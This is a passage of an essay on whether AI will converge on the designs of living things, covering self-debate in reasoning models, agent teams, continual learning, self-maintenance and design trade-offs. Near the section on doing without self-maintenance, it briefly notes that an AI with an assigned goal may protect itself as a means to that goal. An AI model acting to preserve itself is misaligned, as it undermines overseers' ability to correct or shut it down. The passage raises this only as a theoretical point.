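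Kim and colleagues gave the small Qwen model no such examples, but it had already learned from a vast amount of human text. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares large models with earlier technologies for passing on culture. Evans, also a co-author of that paper, makes much the same point with Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, describing every parameter of a language model as a residue of human communication. If that is right, we should expect such a model to inherit a conversational style of reasoning.

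Reinforcement learning can make a model's rare habit common if the habit earns more reward. Suppose a model argues with itself in 2 per cent of its attempts, and those attempts succeed twice as often as the rest. If each round of training doubles the odds of arguing, the habit appears in more than half of attempts after six rounds. Training can only strengthen a habit that already appears sometimes, and the model may have first learned this one from human text.

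The outcome of reinforcement learning can depend heavily on the text a model was trained on beforehand. In a 2025 study by Kanishk Gandhi and colleagues, Qwen-2.5-3B already checked its work and backed out of dead ends before any reinforcement learning, while Llama-3.2-3B seldom did, and Qwen then gained far more from the same training. Llama caught up when it was first trained on mathematical text rich in these habits, but not when the text contained few of them. The study examined checking and backtracking rather than dialogue.

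A direct test would be to train two models from scratch. One would learn from text without conversations, interviews, forum threads or questions that the writer goes on to answer. The other would learn from text with an equal amount of material on similar topics removed at random. Both would then get the same reinforcement learning, with rewards only for correct answers. If the first model still developed a dialogue with itself, that would be good evidence for convergence. If it became as accurate as the second while reasoning in a monologue, the dialogue would look like a style inherited from the training text.

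Even this test wouldn't remove all human influence, because a good textbook answers objections that no one in it has raised. A cleaner version would train a model only on computer-generated programs and puzzles. Researchers couldn't then search its reasoning for words such as "wait", so they would have to test whether one part of the process makes proposals and another part rejects them. I expect some kind of checking would appear, since it helps in almost any search. But this would be a much weaker convergence than one on social organisation, because a chess program also tries moves and rejects them, and people don't consider it a society.

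### When several agents beat one

If one model can produce a useful debate on its own, it has less need for other agents. The finding that Evans and colleagues use to support societies of agents could therefore also explain why a single model might do well without one. Separate agents seem to help mainly when the work can be divided into parts.

In January 2026 Google researchers reported testing 180 arrangements of AI agents on several kinds of task, with similar limits on how much text each arrangement could use. On financial analysis, where agents could examine different information at the same time, a team with a coordinator did 81 per cent better than a single agent. On a planning task in which each step depended on the last, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent, because messages between agents used up text that a single agent could have used for reasoning.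 Teams also tended to stop helping once a single agent could solve about 45 per cent of a task's problems. Models have improved since, so single agents may now reach that level on more tasks.

Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic saw both effects in one project, which he described in February 2026. Sixteen copies of Claude worked at the same time on a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. They wrote about 100,000 lines for roughly $20,000, and the result could compile the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system. While there were many separate faults to fix, each copy could take a different one. But compiling Linux was one large task, so all the copies ran into the same fault, fixed it and overwrote one another's work. Carlini solved this by letting an existing compiler handle most of the files, so that each copy looked for faults in different files.

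Voting has a related weakness, because copies of one model often make the same mistakes. Suppose a model answers 70 per cent of questions correctly. If 11 copies made independent mistakes, a majority vote would be right about 92 per cent of the time. But if every copy gives the same wrong answer to 20 per cent of the questions, adding votes cannot raise the score above 80 per cent. Different models make more varied mistakes, which is a good reason to mix them, as human teams mix people with different training.

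### Copies and kin

It is misleading to compare agents that are copies of one model to perfect relatives in Hamilton's rule (*r* = 1), because organisms cooperate with relatives only to the extent that helping passes on shared genes.

| | Cells in a body | Honeybee workers | Copies of an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they share | Almost all their genes | Three-quarters of their genes on average, if they have the same father | All their parameters |
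| How they pass on what they learn | Chemical and electrical signals | Dances that show where food is | Messages, or changes to parameters that engineers can combine |
| Why they cooperate | Egg and sperm carry their genes | The queen's offspring carry many of their genes | Training and instructions |
| A typical internal problem | Cancer | Workers that lay their own eggs | Mistakes that every copy makes |

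Copies of an AI model can have identical parameters but opposite goals. When DeepMind's AlphaZero taught itself chess, one network played both sides, and each side played to beat the other. Their shared parameters did not lead them to cooperate, because neither side had descendants and the rules rewarded only winning. Engineers can also make very different models cooperate by giving them a common task.

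Combining what different members have learned is also much easier for AI than for living things. A bee can show another bee where the flowers are, but can't pass on its memory of flying there. During AI training, thousands of chips can each process different data with the same network and average the resulting changes at every step. Averaging works less well for copies that have learned separately for a long time, because their parameters may no longer be compatible. These copies can still exchange messages, as people do.

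The slime mould *Dictyostelium* may be the closest living parallel to a temporary team of AI agents. Its cells live separately until food runs out, then gather by the thousand to form a stalk topped with spores. About a fifth of the cells die forming the stalk, and some strains cheat by producing more than their share of the spores. An AI agent can also join a group for one job and stop running when it ends. Unlike the stalk cells, though, it doesn't give up offspring by stopping, because engineers can start another copy from the same file.

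Living groups need ways to limit cheating of this kind. Animals start each generation from a single cell, and honeybee workers eat eggs that other workers lay. A team of AI copies has no rival genes, so its builders have no similar reason to adopt such arrangements, at least as long as people rather than the agents decide which copies run.

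## Adaptability and self-maintenance

A team of AI agents can replace a lost member by starting another copy from the same file, but the file contains nothing that the lost agent learned on the job. Animals have no such file, so they have to keep learning and healing throughout their lives. Pezzulo and Levin think current AI largely lacks this kind of flexibility. Other writers argue that no machine could have it without maintaining itself.

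"Adaptability" can mean at least four things, and AI systems in 2026 have them to very different degrees.

| Ability | In an animal | In AI systems in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapting within a task | A crow bends a wire to hook out food | Language models pick up a new rule from a few examples |
| Continual learning | A bird remembers this autumn's hiding places for seeds as well as how to fly | Most models in use have fixed parameters, but agents can keep notes |
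| Repair after damage | A flatworm regrows its head | Software can restart a crashed program, but robots need technicians |
| Setting new goals | A child invents a game | Agents choose their own subgoals, but people usually supply the final goal |

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) traces the ability to adapt within a task to 2020, when language models learned new tasks from examples in the prompt while their parameters stayed fixed. But the model itself keeps none of what it learned once the conversation ends.

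In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tried to fix this by giving agents an external memory. The agents served simulated bank customers in 97 tasks, with about 700 policy documents to search, and attempted each task four times. After each attempt, the agent wrote itself a short rule for next time. When agents running on Mistral Large, an openly available model, learned only whether they had succeeded, their success rate rose to 1.6 times that of an agent without memory. When they also saw the correct steps after each failure, it rose to 2.6 times. With the same corrections, Claude Sonnet 5's success rate rose from 24.8 to 39.7 per cent.

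Tablan and his co-authors work for the company that makes the memory system. The agents also repeated the same 97 tasks, so the experiment mostly shows that they can remember how to solve a problem, which is easier than learning a job. Claude's average stayed below 40 per cent even with the correct steps for the tasks it had failed, although this average includes the first attempts, when the memory was empty.

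Machines are worse at repair. In 2015 Antoine Cully and colleagues showed that a six-legged robot with a broken leg could find a new way of walking in under two minutes, but the leg stayed broken. In 2025 engineers at Columbia University described robots made of magnetic bars that could add more bars to their bodies. One used an extra bar as a walking stick and went downhill about two-thirds faster. But it couldn't make the bars itself, and Pezzulo and Levin note that self-constructing robots still need someone else to make their parts.

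On goals, they point out that people still supply most of the data, tasks and rewards from which AI learns, but that this is changing quickly as developers make more use of self-play and rewards for curiosity.

### Two failures of continual learning

In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small neural network on sums that involved adding one, then on sums that involved adding two, and found that it quickly lost the ability to do the first set. This problem, called catastrophic forgetting, happens because the same connections store both skills, and training on the new one changes them without preserving the old one.

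Forgetting doesn't always destroy what a network has stored. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes an experiment in which language models were trained on twenty facts, one after another. Later training could stop a model from using an earlier fact, but sometimes the model still gave that fact a raised probability. Similarly, people sometimes can't recall a name but recognise it at once.

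A network can also lose its ability to learn new things, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues demonstrated this in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), using photographs of 1,000 kinds of thing. They trained a network to tell one pair apart, such as cats and houses, then another pair, and so on. Accuracy on the current pair fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th. The tasks had not become harder, and forgetting can't explain the decline because each test covered only the current pair.

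The team's fuller study, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), includes a simulated ant-like robot that learned to walk by trial and error. On a floor that never changed, it improved for about 3 million steps, then got worse, and after 20 million steps it failed every time. The data it learned from still changed, because its own behaviour kept changing. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Abbas, Zhao and colleagues found that agents also lose the ability to learn when they cycle through a series of Atari games.

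Dohare and colleagues found that many units in the failing networks had stopped responding to almost any input, while others had become alike. Larger networks lost less plasticity than small ones, but they still lost some. A systematic test on large language models was too expensive in 2024, so these experiments don't show how badly today's largest models would be affected.

### Remedies

Engineers have several ways to deal with these failures, and some have a clear counterpart in biology.

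| Remedy | How it works | Closest counterpart in living things |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Training mixes old examples with new ones | Sleeping rats reactivate patterns of brain activity from earlier in the day |
| Fast and slow memory | One part stores an experience at once, and another absorbs it gradually | The hippocampus and the neocortex |
| Renewal of unused units | The training program resets the units that contribute least | Mice grow new neurons in the hippocampus all their lives, and many soon die |
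| External memory | The agent writes notes and looks them up later | A person's notebook |
| Periodic retraining | Engineers train a new model on old and new data together | A new generation, although children don't inherit memories |

Replay in AI probably wasn't just copied from the brain. Long-Ji Lin described it for learning agents in 1992, two years before Matthew Wilson and Bruce McNaughton published their well-known recordings of it in sleeping rats. In 1995 James McClelland, McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly used forgetting in artificial networks to explain why brains have two memory systems. If many memories share the same connections, the connections have to change slowly, or each new memory will damage the old ones. An animal therefore needs a separate store for things it must remember after seeing them once.

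This problem is some of the better evidence for the middle claim, because brains and artificial networks share it. However, later engineers borrowed from neuroscience. DeepMind's researchers based a 2017 method on the way synapses stabilise. The method makes a network's most important connections harder to change.

Dohare and colleagues' own remedy is to renew unused units. Their method gives every unit a running score for usefulness,

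*u* ← 0.99 *u* + 0.01 |*h*| Σ |*w*|

where *h* is the unit's current output and the *w*s are the strengths of its outgoing connections. A unit that is usually silent, or that hardly affects other units, ends up with a low score. The method gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming connections and sets its outgoing ones to zero, so that the change doesn't disturb what the network already does. The new unit then has a period of protection in which to become useful. In one experiment, this replaced about one unit in a layer of 512 every 200 updates.

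With renewal and a slight penalty on strong connections, the simulated ant kept improving for all 50 million steps. Dohare and colleagues compare the method to variation and selection in evolution, and trace the idea to Oliver Selfridge's Pandemonium, a 1959 design for recognising patterns. Selfridge had natural selection in mind, so some of the method's resemblance to evolution comes from his design. Penalising strong connections without renewal also preserved plasticity on the photographs, for at least 5,000 tasks. *An Analysis of Streaming Deep Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Continual Learning* (2026) tests renewal in robot learning, alongside a method that keeps the signals within each layer in a steady range.

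External memory is the least lifelike of the popular remedies, and it has practical advantages over changing the model. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) argues that further training is expensive, may damage general abilities and offers no reliable way to undo a mistake, whereas an agent can correct its notes without changing the model. One agent can also use another's notes. When Tablan and colleagues gave Mistral the memory that Claude had built, Mistral's success rate rose by 22.4 percentage points, while Claude's rose by 6.6 points with Mistral's memory.

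Notes can still interfere with one another. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns a rule from one kind of bug and then applies it to a different kind, because all its tasks share one memory. Moving lessons out of the network and into a file doesn't remove the need to decide where each one applies.

Retraining from scratch avoids both failures, since the new network starts with all its plasticity and sees the old data again. No individual animal can do this, but a species does something similar, because brains also become less plastic with age and each generation starts with new ones. Retraining has an advantage over this, since the new model can learn from all of its predecessor's data.

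Developers have little need for a lifelike solution such as continual learning if they can store their data and pay for retraining, but they can't always do so. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) studied Bosch machines that had produced 25 product configurations over five years and generated too much sensor data to store and retrain on repeatedly. Continual learning cut cost indicators by more than 40 per cent compared with the alternatives tested.

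### Borrowing from life

Pezzulo and Levin's five design principles go well beyond learning.

- Living things are autonomous at every scale, so a cell in a body still pursues goals of its own.
- They grow from active parts that assemble themselves.
- They continually rebuild themselves, because their parts age and die.
- They use physical constraints. Electric fields in an embryo, for example, guide where organs form.
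- Their parts signal constantly, so that a goal held by the whole can direct cells that know nothing of it.

Two of their examples show how much these principles can achieve together. One is the tadpole that can learn from what it sees through an eye on its tail. The other is a flatworm in water containing barium, which blocks channels that its cells use to control their electrical state. The worm's head quickly disintegrates, but it grows a new one that tolerates barium. Its cells do this by changing the activity of only a handful of their tens of thousands of genes, although the worms had never encountered barium in their history. Nobody knows how the cells find the right genes so quickly, and no robot can do anything comparable.

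Pezzulo and Levin think AI should borrow these principles, but their own account gives a reason to doubt that AI will develop them unaided. Living things have to rebuild themselves because their parts are unreliable. Engineers work hard to isolate software from hardware faults, so that a program can treat every stored bit as correct. As long as reliable chips are affordable, engineers have little need to design systems that rebuild themselves.

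Bennett makes the related recommendation to delegate adaptation to the lowest possible level. In most computers, the software adapts but the hardware beneath it doesn't. In a body, cells and tissues adapt too, and Bennett argues that this is why organisms adapt better than AI.

Pezzulo and Levin give the example of a newt's kidney tubule, which normally has eight to ten cells around its wall. If experimenters make the cells larger by giving them extra copies of the genome, fewer cells form a tubule of the same size. If the cells are enormous, a single cell bends around on itself, leaving a channel down the middle. The body needs no special plan for giant cells, because the cells themselves adjust how they form a tube.

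Bennett's theory is that a system adapts best if its rules are as loose as its task allows, since a loose rule leaves more options when conditions change. In experiments with binary arithmetic, choosing the loosest workable rule instead of the simplest one improved the rate of correct generalisation by 110 to 500 per cent. This supports the preference for loose rules, but the experiments didn't compare hardware that adapts with hardware that doesn't. Bennett's early examples of machines that delegate control include soft robots and self-organising nanoparticles.

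### Does general intelligence need something at stake?

If general intelligence turned out to require self-maintenance, that would provide much of the support the strong claim needs. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined "autopoiesis" for a network of processes that produces the parts that carry out those processes and the boundary that holds the parts together. In a cell, enzymes help build the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting apart. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars rather than its own parts.

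In 2019, Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio applied a similar idea to robots, proposing to give them soft bodies full of sensors and make them keep their internal states within a safe range. A robot that could come to harm would have a reason to care what happened, and they hoped this would make its behaviour more intelligent and flexible.

*How Organisms Come to Know the World* (Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman, 2022) gives the most detailed argument that AI needs self-maintenance. The argument is roughly as follows.

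1. General intelligence requires finding new uses for things.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and one use doesn't follow logically from another.
3. An algorithm can only derive what follows from the categories that its designers, or its training, have given it.
4. To notice that a new use matters, a system needs goals of its own, and only a system that maintains itself has those.
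5. So no algorithm, with or without a robot body, can be an AGI.

Their main example is an engine block. It belongs in a car, but it can also be a paperweight, a rack for wine bottles or a tool for cracking coconuts. Its use as a paperweight doesn't imply that it can open a coconut. Suppose a robot has to open a coconut using only the block. It might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, but it wouldn't know that these properties matter more than the block's ability to slide to the left. If the solution takes several such steps, with no sign of progress until the last, Roli and colleagues think the robot could succeed only by luck.

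Jaeger (2023) also argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that living things, unlike algorithms, can set their own goals because they make themselves.

### Problems with the argument

It seems wrong to conclude that no algorithm can find the uses because nobody can list them. Any use that a person can describe in under a thousand characters appears in the finite list of all texts of that length. The list is far too long to check in full, which makes finding new uses a problem of search and testing, not an uncomputable one. Computers can search and test with varying success.

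Having fixed sensors need not stop a robot from forming new concepts, even though it can only receive the signals they provide. An eye also has a fixed set of receptors, and people still form new concepts from what it sends them. In reply to a similar objection, Roli and colleagues argue that the designers of a learning system determine which patterns it can find and what counts as improvement. Evolution did much the same for animals, which didn't choose to find sugar sweet or injuries painful.

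Blind luck is also a weak objection for anyone who accepts evolution, since mutations are blind and natural selection has still produced many new uses for old parts. In OpenAI's 2019 hide-and-seek experiment, some seekers learned to stand on a box and move it beneath them to get over the hiders' walls, which the researchers hadn't expected. Roli and colleagues could object that the simulation's rules already allowed this, but the same objection would apply to cracking a coconut with an engine block, which the laws of physics already allow.

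Mathematics is the hardest case for their thesis. They use it to illustrate insight that algorithms lack, and quote Andrew Wiles, who described research as stumbling around a dark room until one finds the light switch. Since then, Claude has done much of the work of proving the Riemann hypothesis, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in November 2026. A defender could credit the insight to Levent Alpöge, who chose the approach, but Claude suggested some of the later steps. Refusing to count this as discovery because a computer did it would make the thesis true by definition.

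In the forum discussion *thoughts on paper how organisms come to know the world*, one participant disputes a narrower claim by Roli and colleagues, that an AI's actions do not come from the history of its internal organisation. The participant replies that a language model has gigabytes of such history in its parameters, and more in the text it is working on. This is right about memory, but Roli and colleagues mean the history of a system whose organisation produces and maintains itself, and a language model's parameters don't do that. However, Roli and colleagues have shown only that AI lacks this kind of history, not that it needs it.

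Finally, Roli and colleagues take seriously the objection that observers might be unable to tell a good enough imitation from a real agent. They answer that their theory explains more about living things than a purely algorithmic one would. That may be true, but a robot that reliably opened coconuts in ways nobody foresaw would have the ability they say it can't have, whichever theory best explains organisms.

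### Doing without self-maintenance

Self-maintenance gives an animal a standard of good and bad, keeps its body working and preserves what it has learned. A machine can get all three without maintaining itself. An assigned objective defines success, technicians replace its parts, and a copy of its parameters preserves what it has learned if the hardware fails. Pezzulo and Levin make a similar concession when they call autonomy a precondition for everything else in organisms, "but not necessarily in artificial systems".

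Engineers can repair some faults from a great distance. In 2024 they got Voyager 1, about 24 billion kilometres away, to send usable data again after a memory chip failed, by moving the affected code elsewhere in its memory. But they could not have replaced a broken antenna. A machine that had to last for centuries beyond anyone's reach would therefore benefit far more from being able to make its own parts than one that people can service. Most AI systems do not operate under those conditions.

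Having a stake in its own survival, as living things do, also isn't enough to give a system open-ended intelligence. *Modelling the Threat from AI* points out that bacteria pursued their own survival long before any creature could think. They have maintained themselves for billions of years, but a single bacterium can learn very little. People can give up food, safety or even their lives for a cause, so human goals are not tied tightly to survival.

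An assigned objective may leave out something important, and when circumstances change, someone has to notice and revise it. A self-maintaining system has a standard that applies in every situation, because whatever happens will either help it survive or not. That may be an advantage for an unsupervised machine, but survival is a poor guide to most intellectual work. An AI whose goal is to stay running has no reason to prefer a correct proof to a wrong one, unless its survival depends on getting the proof right. An AI with an assigned goal may also protect itself as a means to that goal.

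Zare (2026), in *Cultivating Machine Intelligence*, proposes removing assigned objectives. Self-maintaining units would compete for a limited supply of computational energy, without a reward function or human grader. Zare predicts that specialisation and curiosity would emerge, but no experiment yet supports these predictions. Zare acknowledges that the equation for allocating energy among units is itself "a designed selection criterion", so people would still have chosen what the units must do to survive.

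### Learning agents with needs

Researchers have built simpler agents whose only task is to keep themselves in good condition. *On Reward Function for Survival* (2016) notes that almost all earlier work had used hand-made rewards, which didn't guarantee that the agent would learn to survive. The paper instead defines the problem as maximising the agent's probability of surviving many steps into the future.

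A more common approach is homeostatically regulated reinforcement learning, which *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reviews. The agent has internal variables, such as energy and water, and each has a preferred level called a set point. Its drive, *D*, measures how far it is from these set points, and its reward is the reduction in drive from one moment to the next:

*r* = *D*(before) − *D*(after)

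Suppose the set point for energy is 10 and the drive is the distance from it. If the agent's energy is at 6, food worth 4 units lowers the drive from 4 to 0 and earns a reward of 4. If its energy is at 10, the same food raises the drive from 0 to 4, and the reward is −4. The agent can therefore learn to eat only when it needs to, even though eating itself has no fixed reward.

*Continuous Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning for Self-Regulated Autonomous Agents* (2021) describes an agent whose internal state kept changing. It learned to stay in balance, which required constant action. In *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), an agent needed two resources from different places. It wandered at first, but after about 14,000 rounds of training it walked straight to a resource when it ran short and kept both internal variables near their set points.

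These agents show that a machine can regulate itself flexibly, but they regulate themselves because a researcher assigned that objective. They support the reply to Roli and colleagues better than the thesis. The agents' energy is only a number, and they don't produce or repair any of their own parts. The experiments also don't test whether having needs makes an agent more adaptable. That would require comparing them with agents that have ordinary objectives and equal training, in a world that then changes in ways nobody prepared either group for.

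A robot with other work to do has to balance its needs against its task. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) proposes subtracting a cost when variables such as temperature or strain on the motors leave their safe range, with a weight, *λ*, that sets how much this cost matters. In its simplest form,

total reward = task reward − *λ* × homeostatic cost

The framework is meant to prevent success at the task from making up for serious internal damage. In this simple version, whether it does so depends on the reward, the homeostatic cost and *λ*. If a job earns 100 points and burning out a motor has a homeostatic cost of 10, a robot with *λ* = 1 gains 90 points by burning out the motor, while a robot with *λ* = 20 loses 100. An engineer has to choose *λ*, and the right choice depends on what a new motor costs. An animal has no such choice because it can't replace its heart.

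## Whether the four demands together leave only one design

Engineers can meet any one of the four demands without copying life. For example, they can save energy by serving many users with one network, or keep a robot working by having a technician repair it. Defenders of convergence can reply that an AGI would have to meet all four demands at once, and that a shortcut for one may make another harder. Sharing a network saves less energy if each user wants an agent that keeps learning something different. If such conflicts rule out nearly everything except the designs of living things, the strong claim becomes much more plausible.

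### The case for few solutions

Cao and Yamins (2021) make a general argument for this view in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*. They wanted to explain why networks that learn only to name objects also predict activity in the visual cortex of monkeys. Their answer is the contravariance principle: the harder a task is, the fewer systems can do it, and the more alike those systems are likely to be. For example, many networks could tell two simple shapes apart on a grey background, and they might have little in common, but far fewer could sort photographs into 1,000 categories.

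Cao and Yamins call task A harder than task B if every system that can do A can also do B. The solutions to A are then a subset of the solutions to B, so A can't have more solutions than B. They admit that this definition makes the principle a tautology, and they don't claim that any task has a unique solution. They also point out that evolution may have found one of several very different solutions by accident. In that case, artificial systems that do the same task needn't resemble the brain.

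Moman's point that a new demand never enlarges the set of workable designs follows the same logic. An AGI has to solve visual problems and engineering problems and reason well and get its facts right, and each "and" adds a demand. Allowing an alternative with "or" can enlarge the set. Moman thinks life became more diverse because mutations kept adding options and organisms in different environments faced different problems.

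Moman expects the "ands" to dominate in AI, since new chips and better transformers will mostly deliver existing solutions more efficiently. This seems the weakest step, because Moman's own rule of thumb counts new hardware as a source of divergence, and engineers can invent parts that no organism has.

### Fewer designs can still be very different

In an invented example, eleven robot designs are numbered 0 to 10 by how many tenths of their computing happens outside the body. Designs 3 to 7 waste energy because they need both a heavy computer and a constant radio link. Design 10 can't control its body because its signals arrive too late. Design 2 can't follow a conversation, and design 8 can't keep learning. Any real set of demands would also remove some designs and leave others.

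| Demands so far | Designs left | Average difference between two designs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 10 | 4.0 |
| Energy efficiency | 0, 1, 2, 8, 9, 10 | 5.3 |
| Plus embodiment | 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 | 5.0 |
| Plus social ability | 0, 1, 8, 9 | 5.7 |
| Plus adaptability | 0, 1, 9 | 6.0 |

The four demands together remove eight of the eleven designs, but the remaining three differ more on average than the original eleven did, because the compromise designs between them are gone. Adding demands can never increase the largest difference between two designs, but here it only falls from 10 to 9. Whether real demands would leave a group of similar designs or a few very different ones is an engineering question that can't be settled by logic.

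### Harder tasks in real networks

Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) tested the contravariance principle on 3,400 small networks in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*. The tasks included remembering the latest signal on several channels and tracking a position from speed and direction. For each task, the researchers trained 50 networks from different random starting points until all the networks performed about equally well. The researchers then made the tasks harder, for example by adding channels.

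Harder tasks made the networks' computations more alike. Their activity unfolded in more similar ways, and their error rates varied less when the researchers made them remember for longer than they had in training. But their connections became less alike, even after the researchers reordered the units to find the closest match. Two of life's organisational principles, economy of wiring and modularity, are properties of those connections. Networks with different connections could still be equally modular, but this experiment gives no reason to expect it.

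In *Contravariance Theory*, Yamins and Nayebi (2026) see these results as support for the principle. They reply that many sets of connections can do the same computation, because a network's units can be reordered or some can be redundant. Reordering can't explain the difference here, since Huang and colleagues had already allowed for it, but redundant units might.

Yamins and Nayebi also prove theorems about when two networks must match. In the simplest case, each unit's output stays at zero until its input passes a threshold, and then rises. Suppose that, in two successive layers, weighted sums can turn one network's activity into the other's. A weighted sum can't remove the bend in a unit's output, so the bends must be in the same places in both networks, and this forces individual units to match. The share of units in the earlier layer that match is at least

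*m* / *d*

where *d* is the number of units in the layer and *m* is the smallest number that the task requires there. If a layer has 1,000 units and the task requires 800, at least 80 per cent must match. If the task requires only 100, the theorem guarantees a match for just 10 per cent.

A second theorem assumes agreement only in the last layer. It shows that networks without redundant units then agree in the earlier layers too, except in cases that have zero probability if the parameters are random. Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between brains and artificial networks is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. The Platonic representation hypothesis goes further and predicts agreement even between systems that learn different tasks.

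These theorems partly answer the objection that two systems can match in their overall activity but differ in what each unit does. However, Yamins and Nayebi acknowledge that nobody knows whether brains or current AI models are close to minimal. The theorems also assume that both systems are networks of the same general kind, and they cover only what the units compute. Two networks could match unit for unit even if one is a brain that grew and repairs itself and the other runs on computer chips.

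### Trade-offs and the Pareto front

A design can meet a demand such as energy efficiency to a greater or lesser degree, and improving it in one respect may make it worse in another. Suppose robot A runs for 10 hours on a charge and learns 5 new tasks a week, robot B runs for 5 hours and learns 10 tasks, and robot C runs for 4 hours and learns 8. Nobody would choose C, because B is better at both. The choice between A and B depends on what the buyer needs. A and B are on the Pareto front, the set of designs that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another.

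Biologists have looked for such fronts in animal bodies. *Increasing morphological disparity and decreasing optimality for jaw speed and strength* (Deakin, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) compared the jaws of 121 early vertebrates with hundreds of computer-generated shapes. A long jaw with most of its mass near the hinge closes quickly, while a short, deep jaw withstands more stress. Most early jaws were on the front, though their shapes varied. Later jaws were more varied and, on average, further from the front, perhaps because they also had to do other things.

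Even strong selection doesn't bring every lineage to the front. Walters, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical morphospace reveals mixed optimisation of the avian wing planform*, measured the wings of 1,139 kinds of living bird. Birds that hover, dive or catch insects in flight had wings close to the best shapes for agility. The wings of albatrosses and other marine soarers were only about 65 per cent similar to the best shape for energy-efficient travel. This is perhaps because these birds also have to manoeuvre in shifting winds, but their wings also fell short on a measure that combined low drag with manoeuvrability. Many perching birds fell short on every measure.

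In *The Mass-Longevity Triangle*, Szekely, Korem and colleagues (2015) found a similar spread in how animals live. They plotted body mass against maximum lifespan, both on logarithmic scales, for 2,105 species of mammals and birds. The points roughly filled a triangle with whales, shrews and bats near its corners. The bats and shrews near the corners both weigh a few grams, but the bats can live for about 29 years and the shrews for about 3. Shrews reproduce quickly before predators eat them, while bats avoid many predators by flying.

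Szekely and colleagues explain the triangle with a theory in which three competing tasks produce a triangle of best designs and four produce a tetrahedron, a solid with four corners. If energy efficiency, embodiment, social ability and adaptability compete in this way, they leave a region of best designs. That region shrinks to a point if one design is best at all four. Meeting one demand does sometimes seem to help meet another. In simulations by Gupta and colleagues, bodies that evolved to move well also became more energy-efficient.

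Even energy efficiency alone can favour different designs, depending on whether a network saves energy on its connections or on its activity. Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, studied one of the simplest memory tasks, in which a network receives a number and has to output it after a delay. If strong connections are penalised, the best network holds the number in one steady pattern of activity throughout the delay. If activity is penalised, the best networks behave more like a chain that passes the number along and amplifies it just before the answer is due.

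For a delay *τ* and a network of *N* units, total activity can't fall below about *τ*/*N*, and a suitable chain gets within a factor of about three of this limit. A longer chain therefore needs less activity, but more connections. When both are costly, a simplified calculation gives a best length proportional to

*λ*^(−1/4) *τ*^(3/4)

where *λ* is how heavily the cost of connections counts. Making connections 16 times cheaper thus doubles the best length. But the networks with the least activity were also the most easily disturbed by noise, so a builder who needs reliability has to accept more activity.

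The best trade-off here would differ between brains and chips, because silent units save energy in a brain but usually not on a chip. The set of best possible trade-offs may also differ, since machines can use parts that cells can't make, and cells can do things that machines can't, such as growing new tissue.

### Mortal computation

Geoffrey Hinton's idea of mortal computation, introduced in 2022, describes a trade-off between energy efficiency and adaptability. An analogue chip can save energy by using its physical properties to calculate. For example, it can pass a current through a resistor to multiply a signal by a connection strength. A digital chip instead represents both numbers as bits and flips many switches to multiply them.

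The drawback is that analogue chips vary. Suppose a connection on one chip is 10 per cent stronger than its setting, and the same connection on another chip is 10 per cent weaker. If the first chip needs a strength of 2, training produces a setting of about 1.82. On the second chip, that setting gives a strength of only 1.64. A large network would have billions of such errors. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) explains that learning can work around a device's quirks, but the resulting network is tied to that device.

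In his lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?* (2023), Hinton calls such computation mortal because the knowledge dies with the hardware. A younger device can learn to imitate an older one's outputs before the older device fails, but Hinton describes this as slow and painful, like education. Digital hardware uses more energy and needs precise manufacturing, but many machines can run exactly the same model, and the copies can pool what they learn.

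Digital models could share knowledge far faster than a teacher can pass it on in sentences. Hinton has estimated that a sentence carries only about 100 bits. A model with 100 billion parameters of 8 bits each can send 800 billion bits in one exchange, as many as 8 billion sentences carry. Many of those bits are redundant, so the real advantage is smaller, though still very large.

Engineers can reduce the trade-off between the efficiency of analogue hardware and the ease of copying. They can train a network to tolerate differences between analogue chips, or build digital chips that keep memory beside the processor, which saves some energy and still allows exact copies. They can also train one network on the probabilities that another assigns to every possible answer, which convey more than one correct answer does. But each of these compromises gives up some efficiency or some ease of copying.

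Brains never had this choice, so we can't infer from them that low-power hardware is better for a system that can share what it learns. Hinton thinks digital computation is probably far better at acquiring knowledge, partly because backpropagation, the best method for training networks, scales much better than any method found for analogue hardware. If he is right, economic demand for adaptability could push AI away from the brain's design even as the need for energy efficiency pushes AI towards it.

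### Evolution's extra constraints

Cao and Yamins note that evolution works under constraints that people who build networks don't face, including limits on development, energy and the available biochemical parts.

| Constraint | Effect on organisms | Does AI face it? |
|---|---|---|
| Growth from one cell | Cells have to build the body by dividing, moving and signalling to their neighbours | No, because factories assemble finished parts |
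| Working at every intermediate stage | A new organ has to be useful, or at least harmless, long before it is complete | Rarely, because a prototype can fail without ending the project |
| A narrow channel for heredity | Genes can specify rules for wiring a brain, but not the strength of each synapse | No, because a file can hold every parameter |
| No redesign from scratch | In a giraffe, a nerve from the brain to the voice box runs down the neck and back up again | Partly, because existing chips and software make a fresh start expensive |
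| Local energy supply | An animal has to find its own food and carry its reserves | Yes for a robot away from its charger, but not for a data centre |

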